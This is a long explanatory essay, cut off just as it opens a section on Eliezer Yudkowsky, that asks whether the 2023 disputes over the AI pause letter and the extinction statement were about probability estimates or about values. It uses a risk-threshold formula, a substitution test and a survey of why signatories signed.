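# Whether the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement debates turned on probabilities or values

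## The pause letter, the extinction statement and the broadcast debates of 2023

The pause letter and the extinction statement were public appeals about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In the pause letter, dated 22 March 2023, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published the extinction statement on 30 May. Its signatories held, in a single sentence, that lowering the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority. Scientists debated the fears behind both appeals on stage and online, most prominently at the Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June.

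People rejected the appeals for different reasons. Some thought it very unlikely that AI would ever destroy humanity. Others cared more about the harm AI was already doing, or the good it could do, and would have objected even if they had thought the odds of disaster were fairly high. A refusal to sign looks the same in either case, so it is hard to tell from the headlines whether the disputes of 2023 were mainly about probabilities or values.

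### Existential risk, P(doom) and present harms

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because the population recovered. Writers on AI have often used the term more loosely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives examples from both sides of the debate. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, appeared to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms in a 2023 article. Joy Buolamwini, a critic of the focus on extinction, moved between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence in her book *Unmasking AI* without distinguishing them.

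*P(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The phrase began as shorthand in an online community interested in reasoning and AI, and it spread widely in 2023. People use "doom" to mean different things. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it generally covers extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future. There is no standard method for estimating P(doom), and there are no past cases to base an estimate on.

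*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%, while Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, believes it is effectively zero. The paper gives no time period for either figure, which makes them harder to interpret, because a 10% chance by 2030 is a very different forecast from a 10% chance by 2200.

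*Present harms* are harms from AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions, misinformation, the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Someone can worry about all of these without expecting AI to become more capable.

### GPT-4 and the pause letter

OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that learns to predict the next word across vast amounts of text and can then write, answer questions and produce computer code. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored around the bottom tenth. The company also warned that GPT-4 still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

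The pause letter is dated eight days after that release. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's founders include the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and the Musk Foundation was a major donor. According to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and with the heads of several nonprofits. Other signatories first learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign.

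In the letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the institute and its co-signers called on every AI laboratory to pause training of any model more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The request covered only training, the long and expensive computation that produces a model, so GPT-4 could stay on the market and most AI research could continue. Laboratories and outside experts were to spend the six months writing common safety rules.

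Bengio, Russell and Yampolskiy signed the letter, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. A few researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed, but the letter drew little support from inside the leading laboratories.

Sources disagree on how many people signed the letter. It reached the press about a week after its printed date, and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, says he co-signed on 29 March. That morning, Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, put the total at more than 1,100. On 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800 in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Yet the Future of Life Institute's own FAQs of the same day claimed over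 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, and its newsletter, written by Akhil (2023), claimed over 30,000 signatures in all. A PDF of the letter from 5 May shows 27,565. In March 2024, Anthony Aguirre (2024) also gave a figure of more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*, and an undated counter on the institute's web page for the letter shows 31,810.

The difference between the counts is most likely due to vetting. Somebody shared the letter on social media before the planned release, and false names got onto the list. The news site Pirate Wires reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the rapper Ja Rule's name was near the top. The institute kept collecting signatures but stopped displaying new ones until its staff could catch up on checking them. The low figures from March therefore appear to be counts of displayed names, while the newsletter's figure appears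 to be a count of all signatures received.

Opponents answered within days. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had helped launch Google Brain, called the moratorium "a terrible idea" on Twitter. On 7 April he and LeCun argued against it in a live online discussion, *Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea* (2023), which drew thousands of viewers on YouTube, according to VentureBeat. Bill Gates and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause at about the same time, as ETCentric (2023) noted in *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4*.

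### The extinction statement

In May Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak more freely about AI's potential harms. The same month the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, met President Biden and Vice President Harris to discuss regulation. Altman also told a Senate subcommittee that the risks were serious enough to justify government intervention. All four men then signed the extinction statement.

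The Center for AI Safety, directed by Dan Hendrycks, published the 22-word statement on 30 May. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other dangers on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a pause or any other specific measure.

More than 350 people had signed by that day, according to Kevin Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). The centre had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact, and so avoided the false names that had appeared on the pause letter. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions philosophers, legal scholars, economists and climate scientists among the supporters, as well as AI researchers and executives.

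Hinton, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, but LeCun notably had not signed it when it appeared, and neither had the leaders of Meta, his employer.

### The Munk Debate

Three weeks later, on 22 June, the Canadian organisation Munk Debates brought some of the same people together at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto to debate the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023) records that Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it. On their *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) page, the organisers described the existential concern as a possible loss of control over powerful AI systems whose goals conflict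 with human survival. The audience vote moved three points towards LeCun and Mitchell.

There were other such debates. After the pause letter, for example, the Canadian television host Steve Paikin had the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos and the entrepreneur Jérémie Harris discuss whether AI threatens humanity's existence. The Rotman School of Management lists the programme under the three guests' names.

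The laboratories did not pause and if anything sped up, as Aguirre complained on the letter's first anniversary. The appeals continued. A Future of Life Institute statement of September 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. It has gathered more than 134,000 signatures. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on another letter, which was about building internationally coordinated tools for a slowdown.

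### The camps

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the field in 2023 as badly fractured between an "AI-Safety community", concerned with existential threats, and an "AI-Ethics community", concerned mainly with immediate effects. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Hendrycks were among the researchers worried about extinction. They worried mainly about systems more capable than any that existed then, and about whether anyone could control them.

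Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, two former leaders of Google's work on AI ethics, were among those worried about present harms. (Margaret Mitchell is not the Melanie Mitchell of the Munk Debate.) The three had helped write *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a well-known critique of the race to build ever larger language models. The Future of Life Institute cited that paper in the pause letter's first footnote, but all three publicly objected to the letter. Bender wrote that the dangers lay in the concentration of power in human hands, the reproduction of oppression, and damage to the natural environment and the information people rely on, and had never been about AI becoming too powerful.

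Ng and LeCun spoke for a camp of researchers, company founders and investors who thought the fears were exaggerated. Ng pointed to uses of AI in education, healthcare and food that were already helping people. Roose reported that sceptics in this camp also argued that the technology was still too immature to pose an existential threat.

These labels fit some people badly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, dismissed the idea that AI would destroy the human race, as LeCun did, but he also thought the letter made it harder to tackle harms already occurring. Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, whose work the institute had also cited, complained that non-existential risks got too little attention, but her own research was about how AI already in use could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war. The institute listed discrimination, misinformation and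 harm to workers among the problems it took seriously. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats broad support for the 2023 moratorium as something the safety and ethics communities shared.

The signatories did not divide neatly into camps either. Bengio, Russell, Mostaque and Hadfield signed both appeals. Gates opposed the pause but signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement while their companies continued to build larger models. A person's refusal to sign the pause letter therefore did not reliably indicate what they thought about extinction.

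### Why the reason for refusing matters

Suppose two people refuse to sign the pause letter. Anna thinks the chance that AI causes human extinction this century is one in a million, and would sign if she were convinced it was one in ten. Ben already thinks it is one in ten, but he refuses because he puts the people AI is harming now, or the patients it might help cure, ahead of preventing a disaster that will probably never happen.

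Evidence could change Anna's mind by raising her estimate, for example if developers lost control of a system in experiments or AI advanced much faster than she had expected. The same experiments would not be enough to persuade Ben, who does not dispute the number. Persuading him would take an argument about what people owe to those alive today and to those who might never be born, or about how much danger a society may accept in return for medical progress. Research on AI could in time settle much of the dispute if most opponents of the pause letter were like Anna, but if most were like Ben, the two sides could agree on every forecast and still disagree about a pause.

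## How to tell a dispute about probability from a dispute about values

### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In the 1930s and 1940s, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished two kinds of disagreement, which helps to separate people like Anna from people like Ben (*Facts and Values*, 1963). Two people disagree *in belief* when they hold incompatible beliefs and neither is willing to let the matter drop, as when doctors argue over the cause of an illness. They disagree *in attitude* when one favours something that the other opposes, or favours less, and each wants to change the other's attitude. Stevenson's example is a pair of friends who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Their preferences are not true or false, but they cannot both get what they want.

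People can argue about other people's attitudes without disagreeing in attitude themselves. If two people dispute whether most voters will favour a new tax, they hold different beliefs about the voters but may feel the same about the tax. Similarly, an argument over whether the public wants AI laboratories to pause is a disagreement in belief, whatever the people arguing would like the laboratories to do.

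Arguments about what ought to happen usually contain both kinds of disagreement. In Stevenson's main example, a union wants higher wages and the company refuses, so they disagree in attitude. They may also disagree in belief, for instance about how far the cost of living has risen, or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. The disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs matter. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union can accept this but dismiss it as irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change what either side wants. The disagreement in attitude also determines when the argument ends. The union will stop arguing once the company agrees to the rise, even if they still disagree about the cost of living, but neither side will consider the dispute over if they agree on every fact and the company still refuses.

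In an earlier essay, from 1937, Stevenson observed that a disagreement in attitude may be "rooted in" a disagreement in belief. One person wants to go to the cinema and another to the symphony. The first mentions that the film stars Greta Garbo, and the second that Toscanini is conducting. Either fact might change the other person's mind. But Stevenson thought some disagreements might have no such root. He imagined two people arguing about a public dole, one sympathetic by nature and the other cold. They might discover every consequence of the dole and still disagree about whether it was good. The same could happen if one was poor and unemployed and the other was rich. He insisted only that such disagreements were possible, and did not claim to know how often they happen.

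By these definitions, supporters and opponents of the pause letter disagreed in attitude, because the supporters wanted a pause and the opponents did not. Whether the dispute was about probabilities or values depends on what caused that disagreement. If the opponents would have signed the letter once they shared the supporters' estimate of the danger, the cause was a difference in belief about probability.

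### Risk magnitude and acceptability

Specialists in technological risk draw a similar line between how large a risk is and whether people should accept it. William Lowrance made this distinction central to *Of Acceptable Risk*, a 1976 book that grew out of a study for the US National Academy of Sciences. In *Public safety*, an editorial on the book, Davis (1976) explained that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk but cannot determine whether something is safe, because that requires judging whether its risks are acceptable. That judgement belongs to the public or its representatives.

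*Risk magnitude* is how likely a harm is and how large it would be. Risk analysts often multiply the two. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* (Hansson 2005) gives the example of 200 deep-sea divers who each face a 0.1% chance of dying in an operation. The expected number of deaths is 200 × 0.1%, or 0.2.

Two equally large risks may not be equally acceptable. Hansson points out that it matters whether people endanger themselves or others to make their own fortune. A very large risk can also be worth taking. People who escaped from slavery in the American South risked severe punishment and sometimes death, and many judged that freedom was worth the risk.

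In *Acceptable Risk* (1984, first published 1981), Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked "how safe is safe enough?" They attributed the difficulty of answering partly to missing facts and partly to conflicts between people's values, so better measurement alone would not remove it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies the same separation to AI. It covers scenarios for how probable a catastrophe is, and treats as a separate, normative question how high a probability a benevolent planner would tolerate in return for faster economic growth.

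A person's *acceptability threshold* is the lowest probability of catastrophe at which they think costly action is warranted. Anna would sign the pause letter if she believed the chance was one in ten, so her threshold is at most one in ten. Ben already believes the chance is one in ten and still refuses to sign, so his threshold is higher.

### The threshold formula

Suppose a couple planning an outdoor wedding can hire a tent for £500, and will lose £5,000 if it rains and they have no tent. The tent is worth hiring if the chance of rain is above 10%, because at 10% the expected loss without a tent is £500, the same as the price of hiring one.

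A pause in AI training differs from the tent in one respect, which is that it would probably remove only part of the danger. The calculation therefore needs four terms:

- p is the probability of catastrophe if nobody acts.
- L is how bad the catastrophe would be.
- r is the share of the risk that the action removes.
- C is the cost of the action.

If nobody acts, the expected loss is p × L. If people do act, they pay C and still face the rest of the risk, so their expected loss is C + p × (1 − r) × L. Acting is better when this second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

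p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the threshold, written p*:

p* = C / (r × L)

On this rule, a person should support the action if p is higher than p*. The threshold is lower if the action has smaller downsides, removes more of the risk, or guards against something worse. If C is greater than r × L, the threshold is above 100%, and the action is not worth taking even if catastrophe is certain.

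Doctors use a version of this rule when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treatment and H its harm. If the benefit is nine times the harm, a doctor should treat any patient whose chance of having the disease is above 10%. The two formulas are equivalent if B is the net benefit to a patient who has the disease (r × L − C) and H is the harm to a patient who does not (C).

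Djulbegovic and colleagues also tested whether doctors behave this way. They gave realistic cases to 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians. In the cases about pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, they kept the probability of disease at 50% and varied only the benefits and harms of treatment. Across the survey, fewer physicians chose to treat when the benefits were smaller relative to the harms. Doctors who accept the same probability can therefore make different decisions because the threshold for treating has moved. *The threshold model revisited*, a later paper on the same model, suggests that physicians also differ in the thresholds they apply to similar cases, which could partly explain why medical practice varies so much.

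In the case of AI, p and r are empirical because they concern what will happen, even if that is hard to find out. C and L are partly empirical and partly evaluative. C, the harm from a pause, depends on how much the pause would delay medical research and how many patients would die as a result, which are matters of fact. It also depends on how much those deaths count against the deaths a pause might prevent, which no experiment can answer. L, the badness of extinction, depends on the factual question of how many people would die and the evaluative question of whether it is a further loss that later generations would never exist.

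A threshold therefore depends on beliefs as well as values. Ben might have a high threshold because he puts living patients before future generations, or because he believes that AI is about to cure those patients' diseases. If his reason is the belief about cures, bad news from drug trials could lower his threshold without changing what he cares about. People can also disagree about r, for instance because they doubt that a six-month pause would achieve anything, but holding r fixed makes it easier to see how probabilities and thresholds interact.

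### The substitution test

The *substitution test* is a thought experiment for finding out whether a dispute is about probability or values. Suppose Clara supports a pause and David opposes it. The test considers David's verdict first with Clara's probability of catastrophe and his own threshold for supporting a pause, then with his own probability and Clara's threshold. Their dispute is about probability if only the new probability changes his verdict, and about how they weigh the risk if only the new threshold does. Both probabilities must refer to the same kind of catastrophe and the same period.

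Let L = 1, so that C is the badness of a pause as a fraction of the catastrophe's, and let r = 0.1, so that a pause would reduce a 20% risk to 18%. If a pause is a thousandth as bad as the catastrophe, then C = 0.001 and the threshold is 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%. The table shows five ways Clara and David might differ. Clara supports the pause in all of them.

| Situation | Clara's probability and threshold | David's probability and threshold | David's own verdict | With Clara's probability | With Clara's threshold |
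|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different probabilities | 20%, 1% | 0.12%, 1% | Opposes | Supports | Opposes |
| Different thresholds | 20%, 1% | 20%, 30% | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |
| Cheap pause | 20%, 0.1% | 0.12%, 0.1% | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| Small gaps in both | 20%, 1% | 5%, 10% | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
| Large gaps in both | 20%, 1% | 0.12%, 30% | Opposes | Opposes | Opposes |

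When Clara and David differ only in their probabilities, David opposes the pause because he thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely. At his probability of 0.12%, the expected benefit of a pause is 0.00012, about an eighth of the loss it would cause. At Clara's 20%, the expected benefit is 0.02, twenty times the loss, and he would support the pause. Giving him Clara's threshold would not change his position, because he already has the same one. The 20% and 0.12% figures are the median estimates that two opposing groups of forecasters gave for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

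When Clara and David differ only in their thresholds, both believe the chance of catastrophe is 20%. David sets C, the harm from a pause, at 0.03, thirty times Clara's figure, perhaps because he gives more weight to the patients whom AI might cure in the meantime. His threshold is 30%, so new evidence of danger would win him over only if it raised his estimate by half. This is a dispute about values if he and Clara agree on the facts behind C, such as how many patients would wait longer for a cure. If they disagree on those facts, part of their dispute is empirical, although it is about medicine and not the chance of catastrophe.

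If a pause would sacrifice little, C is only 0.0001 and the threshold is 0.1%. Clara's probability is more than 160 times David's, but both are above the threshold, so the difference doesn't affect whether they support the pause. An observer who heard them arguing about P(doom) could easily assume that they disagreed about the pause too.

The sacrifice involved also depends on what an appeal asks for, so one person can require a higher probability of danger to support one appeal than another. Bill Gates could sign the extinction statement, which named no specific measure, and oppose the pause without changing his estimate of the danger.

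Disputes are harder to classify when the two sides differ slightly on both probability and values. Suppose David puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and has a threshold of 10% for supporting a pause, because he puts the cost at 0.01. Clara could persuade him with evidence that slightly more than doubled his estimate, or with a moral argument that cut his threshold by slightly more than half. David opposes the pause because his estimate is below his threshold, and a large enough change in either would reverse his position, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two divides him from Clara.

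Clara and David may be far apart on both the probability and the threshold for signing. Suppose David's probability is 0.12% and his threshold is 30%. If Clara convinces him that the chance is 20%, it is still below his threshold. If she instead persuades him to lower his threshold to 1%, he still believes the chance is far below that. She would have to change both. If she argued only about probability and won, she might see that David still refused to sign and wrongly conclude that probability had never mattered to him.

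The result also depends on whose mind one is trying to change. Suppose David is trying to turn Clara against the pause. If the gaps between their estimates and between their thresholds are both small, Clara would still support the pause after adopting either one of his numbers alone, because his estimate of 5% is above her threshold of 1%, and his threshold of 10% is below her estimate of 20%. If both gaps are large, adopting either number would change her position, because his estimate of 0.12% is below her threshold and his threshold of 30% is above her estimate. Both results are the opposite of what happens when Clara tries to persuade David. Changing either number alone may therefore leave an opponent of the pause unpersuaded but be enough to persuade a supporter, or the other way round. If the two people differ in only one number, the direction makes no difference.

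### Limits of the test

Applying the test to real people requires knowing their thresholds. A few have named the chance of catastrophe they would accept, but most of those who signed or refused in 2023 never did, and their choices give only a rough bound. Yann LeCun believes the chance of catastrophe is effectively zero, so he would oppose a pause with almost any threshold, and his opposition reveals very little about how he weighs extinction against other things. Roman Yampolskiy's signature is just as uninformative, because with his estimate of 99% he would support a pause unless his threshold was extraordinarily high. The refusal of someone like Ben is more informative because it is surprising given his estimate. If he agrees with the pause's supporters about how much it would reduce the risk, his threshold must be above 10%.

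Values are also easy to miss because people often leave them unstated. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of large language models to analyse interviews about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast. They broke down the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions into premises, which they sorted into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations. Speakers left 42.5% of the evaluations unstated, compared with 4.9% of the forecasts, and the models had to infer the missing premises from the rest of the argument. Someone who counted only stated reasons would therefore overcount disputes about probability relative to disputes about values. The inferred premises are less certain than the stated ones, because the method assumes that speakers meant their arguments to be coherent.

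Koçak and colleagues also separate a root divergence, which stands by itself, from a derivative one, which would disappear if the root were resolved. Stevenson similarly asked what a disagreement is rooted in, but Koçak and colleagues allow more answers, including differences in definitions. Two people who mean different things by "catastrophe" may have no dispute about either probabilities or values.

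The reasons people give in public may not be the ones that move them, and Koçak and colleagues claim only to have analysed expressed reasoning. An executive whose company would lose money in a pause may prefer to argue that catastrophe is improbable, and a campaigner who dislikes the AI industry for other reasons may find that talk of extinction gets more attention. In principle, one could test whether a stated reason is the real one by changing the belief and seeing whether the verdict changes. But if David's estimate rose to 20% and he produced a new objection to the pause, we couldn't tell whether he had been making excuses all along or had sincerely held a threshold of 30%.

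The probability may be too uncertain to substitute. Hansson compares gamblers at a roulette table, who can calculate their odds, with an explorer entering an unknown jungle. The explorer knows there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess at the chance of an attack, and may also meet dangers nobody has heard of. He thinks new technologies are usually more like the jungle, and calls the habit of treating them like roulette the "tuxedo syndrome". Someone who agrees with him may refuse to give any P(doom). Values can also affect which estimates a person will act on, because how much evidence it is reasonable to demand depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong.

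Finally, some people do not decide by multiplying probabilities and losses. Djulbegovic and colleagues told the physicians in the treatment survey the threshold that the standard calculation recommended, but a model that also allowed for intuition and the fear of regret still fitted their choices better.

Others reject the calculation on principle. Hansson contrasts a 1 in 1,000 chance that 1,000 people die with a 1 in 10 chance that 10 people die. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases, but some people think society should try harder to prevent the larger disaster. The formula can accommodate this view by giving the larger disaster a disproportionately high L, but it is much less suited to objections based on rights, consent or fairness. Someone who believes that no company may risk other people's lives without their consent could support a pause at 0.12% as readily as at 20%,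 however large the losses from pausing. Someone who believes that governments have no right to forbid research could oppose a compulsory pause at either figure. Changing the probability would not change either person's mind, which suggests that their positions rest on values. But describing their thresholds as zero and above 100% would attribute to them a calculation that they never made and would not accept.

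## What the two texts say, and why people signed or refused

Thousands of people signed the two appeals, but neither text contains figures for the probabilities or thresholds that the substitution test requires.

### The claims in the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's pause letter combines factual claims, which evidence could in principle settle, with value judgments about what is worth protecting and who should decide. Some claims are mixed, so a reader has to accept both a fact and a value to agree with them. The table lists the main claims in the order they appear.

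| Claim in the pause letter | Kind | What a critic could dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks | Factual | Whether such systems could do serious damage |
| Advanced AI could change the history of life, and people should manage it with matching care | Mixed | How large the change would be, and how much care it warrants |
| Laboratories are in an out-of-control race to build systems that nobody can understand, predict or reliably control | Factual | Whether there is such a race, and how well developers understand their systems |
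| AI systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks | Factual | How well the systems perform |
| Should we let machines spread propaganda, automate all jobs, develop minds that might replace us, or risk losing control of civilisation? | Evaluative | Whether the benefits would justify any of these |
| Unelected technology leaders must not make such decisions | Evaluative | Who has the right to decide |
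| Developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident" of good effects and manageable risks | Mixed | How confident anyone can be, and how confident they need to be |
| The time for independent review and limits on growth is now | Mixed | How close the danger is, and how early to act |
| Society has paused other dangerous technologies before | Factual | Whether those cases resemble AI |

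The letter's factual claims are fairly cautious. It says AI "can" pose profound risks, which would be true even if it probably won't. In support, the institute cited twelve works, ranging from Bender and Gebru's *Stochastic Parrots* paper to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people. The same sentence could therefore remind one reader of biased text and another of human extinction. According to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Bender agreed that the laboratories were in an out-of-control race but denied that anyone had developed what the institute called "digital minds".

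The institute clearly expected readers to answer no to all four "Should we" questions, but the questions depend on very different beliefs about AI. A person can object to a flood of propaganda, or to the loss of fulfilling jobs, without an opinion about extinction. The claim about unelected technology leaders depends even less on the size of the danger. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million could still think a handful of executives had no right to decide how much of the world's work machines should do.

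The sentence about confidence, which the institute printed in bold, comes closest to setting an acceptability threshold. The institute added that the confidence must be well justified and increase with the size of a system's potential effects. This is consistent with the threshold formula, in which a person should tolerate a lower probability of a worse catastrophe. But the institute never specified how much confidence would be enough. It asked for systems that were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase from criminal trials that puts the burden of proof on developers and has no agreed numerical value.

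A footnote in the pause letter lists human cloning, changes to the human germline (genes that pass to later generations), gain-of-function research and eugenics as precedents. People object to these for different reasons. Those who want to restrict gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, mainly fear an accident, while many opponents of eugenics would object to it however small the chance of a disaster.

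The letter's main text does not contain the word "extinction". Its strongest warnings are about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and about losing control of civilisation. The institute used "can", "could" and "might" instead of giving probabilities, so someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who put it at 90% could both agree with the letter.

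### The extinction statement and the word "alongside"

The extinction statement is a single evaluative claim, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority". Accepting it normally requires believing that the risk exists, that people can reduce it, and that it is large enough to deserve attention. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that the signatories did not explain what the dangers were, how severe they were, how to reduce them or who should do so. The signatories also did not say when the catastrophe might happen.

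The factual claims in the Center for AI Safety's short preamble to the statement were about people's opinions of AI. Experts and others, it said, were increasingly discussing a broad range of important and urgent risks, but it could be difficult to voice concerns about the most severe. The centre wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously, meaning that people would both believe this and know that others believed it. Dan Hendrycks described the statement as a "coming out" for industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. An expert who thinks the chance of extinction is 2% may take it very seriously, so a long list of worried experts gives little idea of how probable they think it is.

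The signatories wanted AI to be a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Many readers took "alongside" to mean that the three dangers had equal rank. The Center for AI Safety encouraged this reading in its press release, which announced a "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Hendrycks called for the same level of effort that countries had made against nuclear war. Engadget ran a similar headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan asked whether the threat from AI was "equally pressing" when a pandemic was still under way and the war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent danger.

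The statement compares the *extinction* of humanity by AI with pandemics and nuclear wars of any size, so someone could rank these dangers equally without thinking them equally likely. Suppose a nuclear war has an 8% chance of happening this century and would kill a billion people, and AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion. The expected number of deaths is 80 million in both cases, so someone who ranks dangers by expected deaths could rank the two equally while thinking nuclear war eight times as likely. Anyone who also counted the loss of future generations would accept equal rank at a still lower probability of extinction.

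Others took "alongside" to mean only that the dangers belonged in the same class. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, signed the statement even though he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as risks worth taking seriously but not panicking over. He thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". When he saw the headlines, he realised he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction", and he resolved not to sign group statements again.

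On the weakest reading, governments should spend something on each danger but can spend much more on those that are more likely or easier to reduce. A person who thought nuclear war a hundred times as likely as extinction from AI could accept that. If a signatory meant only this, and a critic refused to sign because AI did not deserve equal rank, the two might have agreed about every probability and every priority and disagreed only about what the sentence meant.

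### Why people signed the pause letter

The best direct evidence of why people signed comes from *Why They're Worried*, by two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023). They emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public addresses, and nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, about a quarter. They spoke to 21 people, and the others replied in writing.

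Almost none of these signatories had much hope that the laboratories would pause for six months, and several thought a pause was unrealistic or the wrong step. A large majority did not envision the apocalyptic scenarios they saw in parts of the letter. They shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast, and they hoped the letter would give developers an excuse to be cautious, prompt governments to act or make the public pay attention.

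Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed the pause letter even though he "disagreed with almost every line". He valued it as the first public statement from many technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. He worried about more convincing phishing emails, political polarisation and the loss of white-collar jobs. "Doomsday is not upon us," he said, adding that he was not saying whether it was coming. Neither his signature nor this remark shows how likely he thought extinction was.

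Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a research director at Northeastern University, thought the letter's request and the reasons for it were both wrong. He signed anyway because the prominent names on the list gave it a chance of making a public impact. The substitution test would do little to explain his signature, since he could want the publicity without wanting the pause.

Joe Kwon, who studied how to make AI models behave as expected in new situations, would have been happy if the letter had drawn attention to AI's risks and to proposed regulations, even if the moratorium failed. James Koppel, a software researcher, also wanted people to take the risks more seriously. He worried most about extinction, and would have given up powerful AI to avoid even a 1% chance of it. The students describe the two men as having "wildly different perspectives" on the most pressing problems, but both signed largely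 to get people to pay more attention to AI's risks.

Many of the signatories' other concerns resembled those of the letter's critics. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was angry that content moderators, whose job is to look at traumatic material, had low pay and no psychological support. He also thought it absurd to build ever more complex AI in a climate emergency. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, feared that a few companies were becoming more powerful than most countries. Bender and Gebru, who had objected to the letter, might have agreed with much of this.

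The sample was small and unrepresentative, as Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge. They heard almost entirely from people who had signed early and were willing to explain why, and MIT was overrepresented. People whom the press had wrongly portrayed as predicting doom may have been especially keen to reply. The students do not report how many people held each view. Their written questions asked people to rate statements from 1 to 5, such as that a moratorium was necessary or that AI would probably do more good than harm, but did not ask for a probability of catastrophe. Wired's report on the study, which MIT News summarised, was too sweeping in saying that relatively few signatories were worried about a looming threat to humanity, because 37 people cannot show how common a view was among tens of thousands.

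People could sign the letter without expecting AI to cause extinction, so its supporters did not all have a high P(doom). This doesn't mean that values united them, because Vardi's concern about phishing and many signatories' fears about jobs were also forecasts, which evidence could prove wrong. A critic who shared Vardi's values might still have refused to sign because he expected better spam filters and plenty of new work.

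### Why Eliezer Yudkowsky refused

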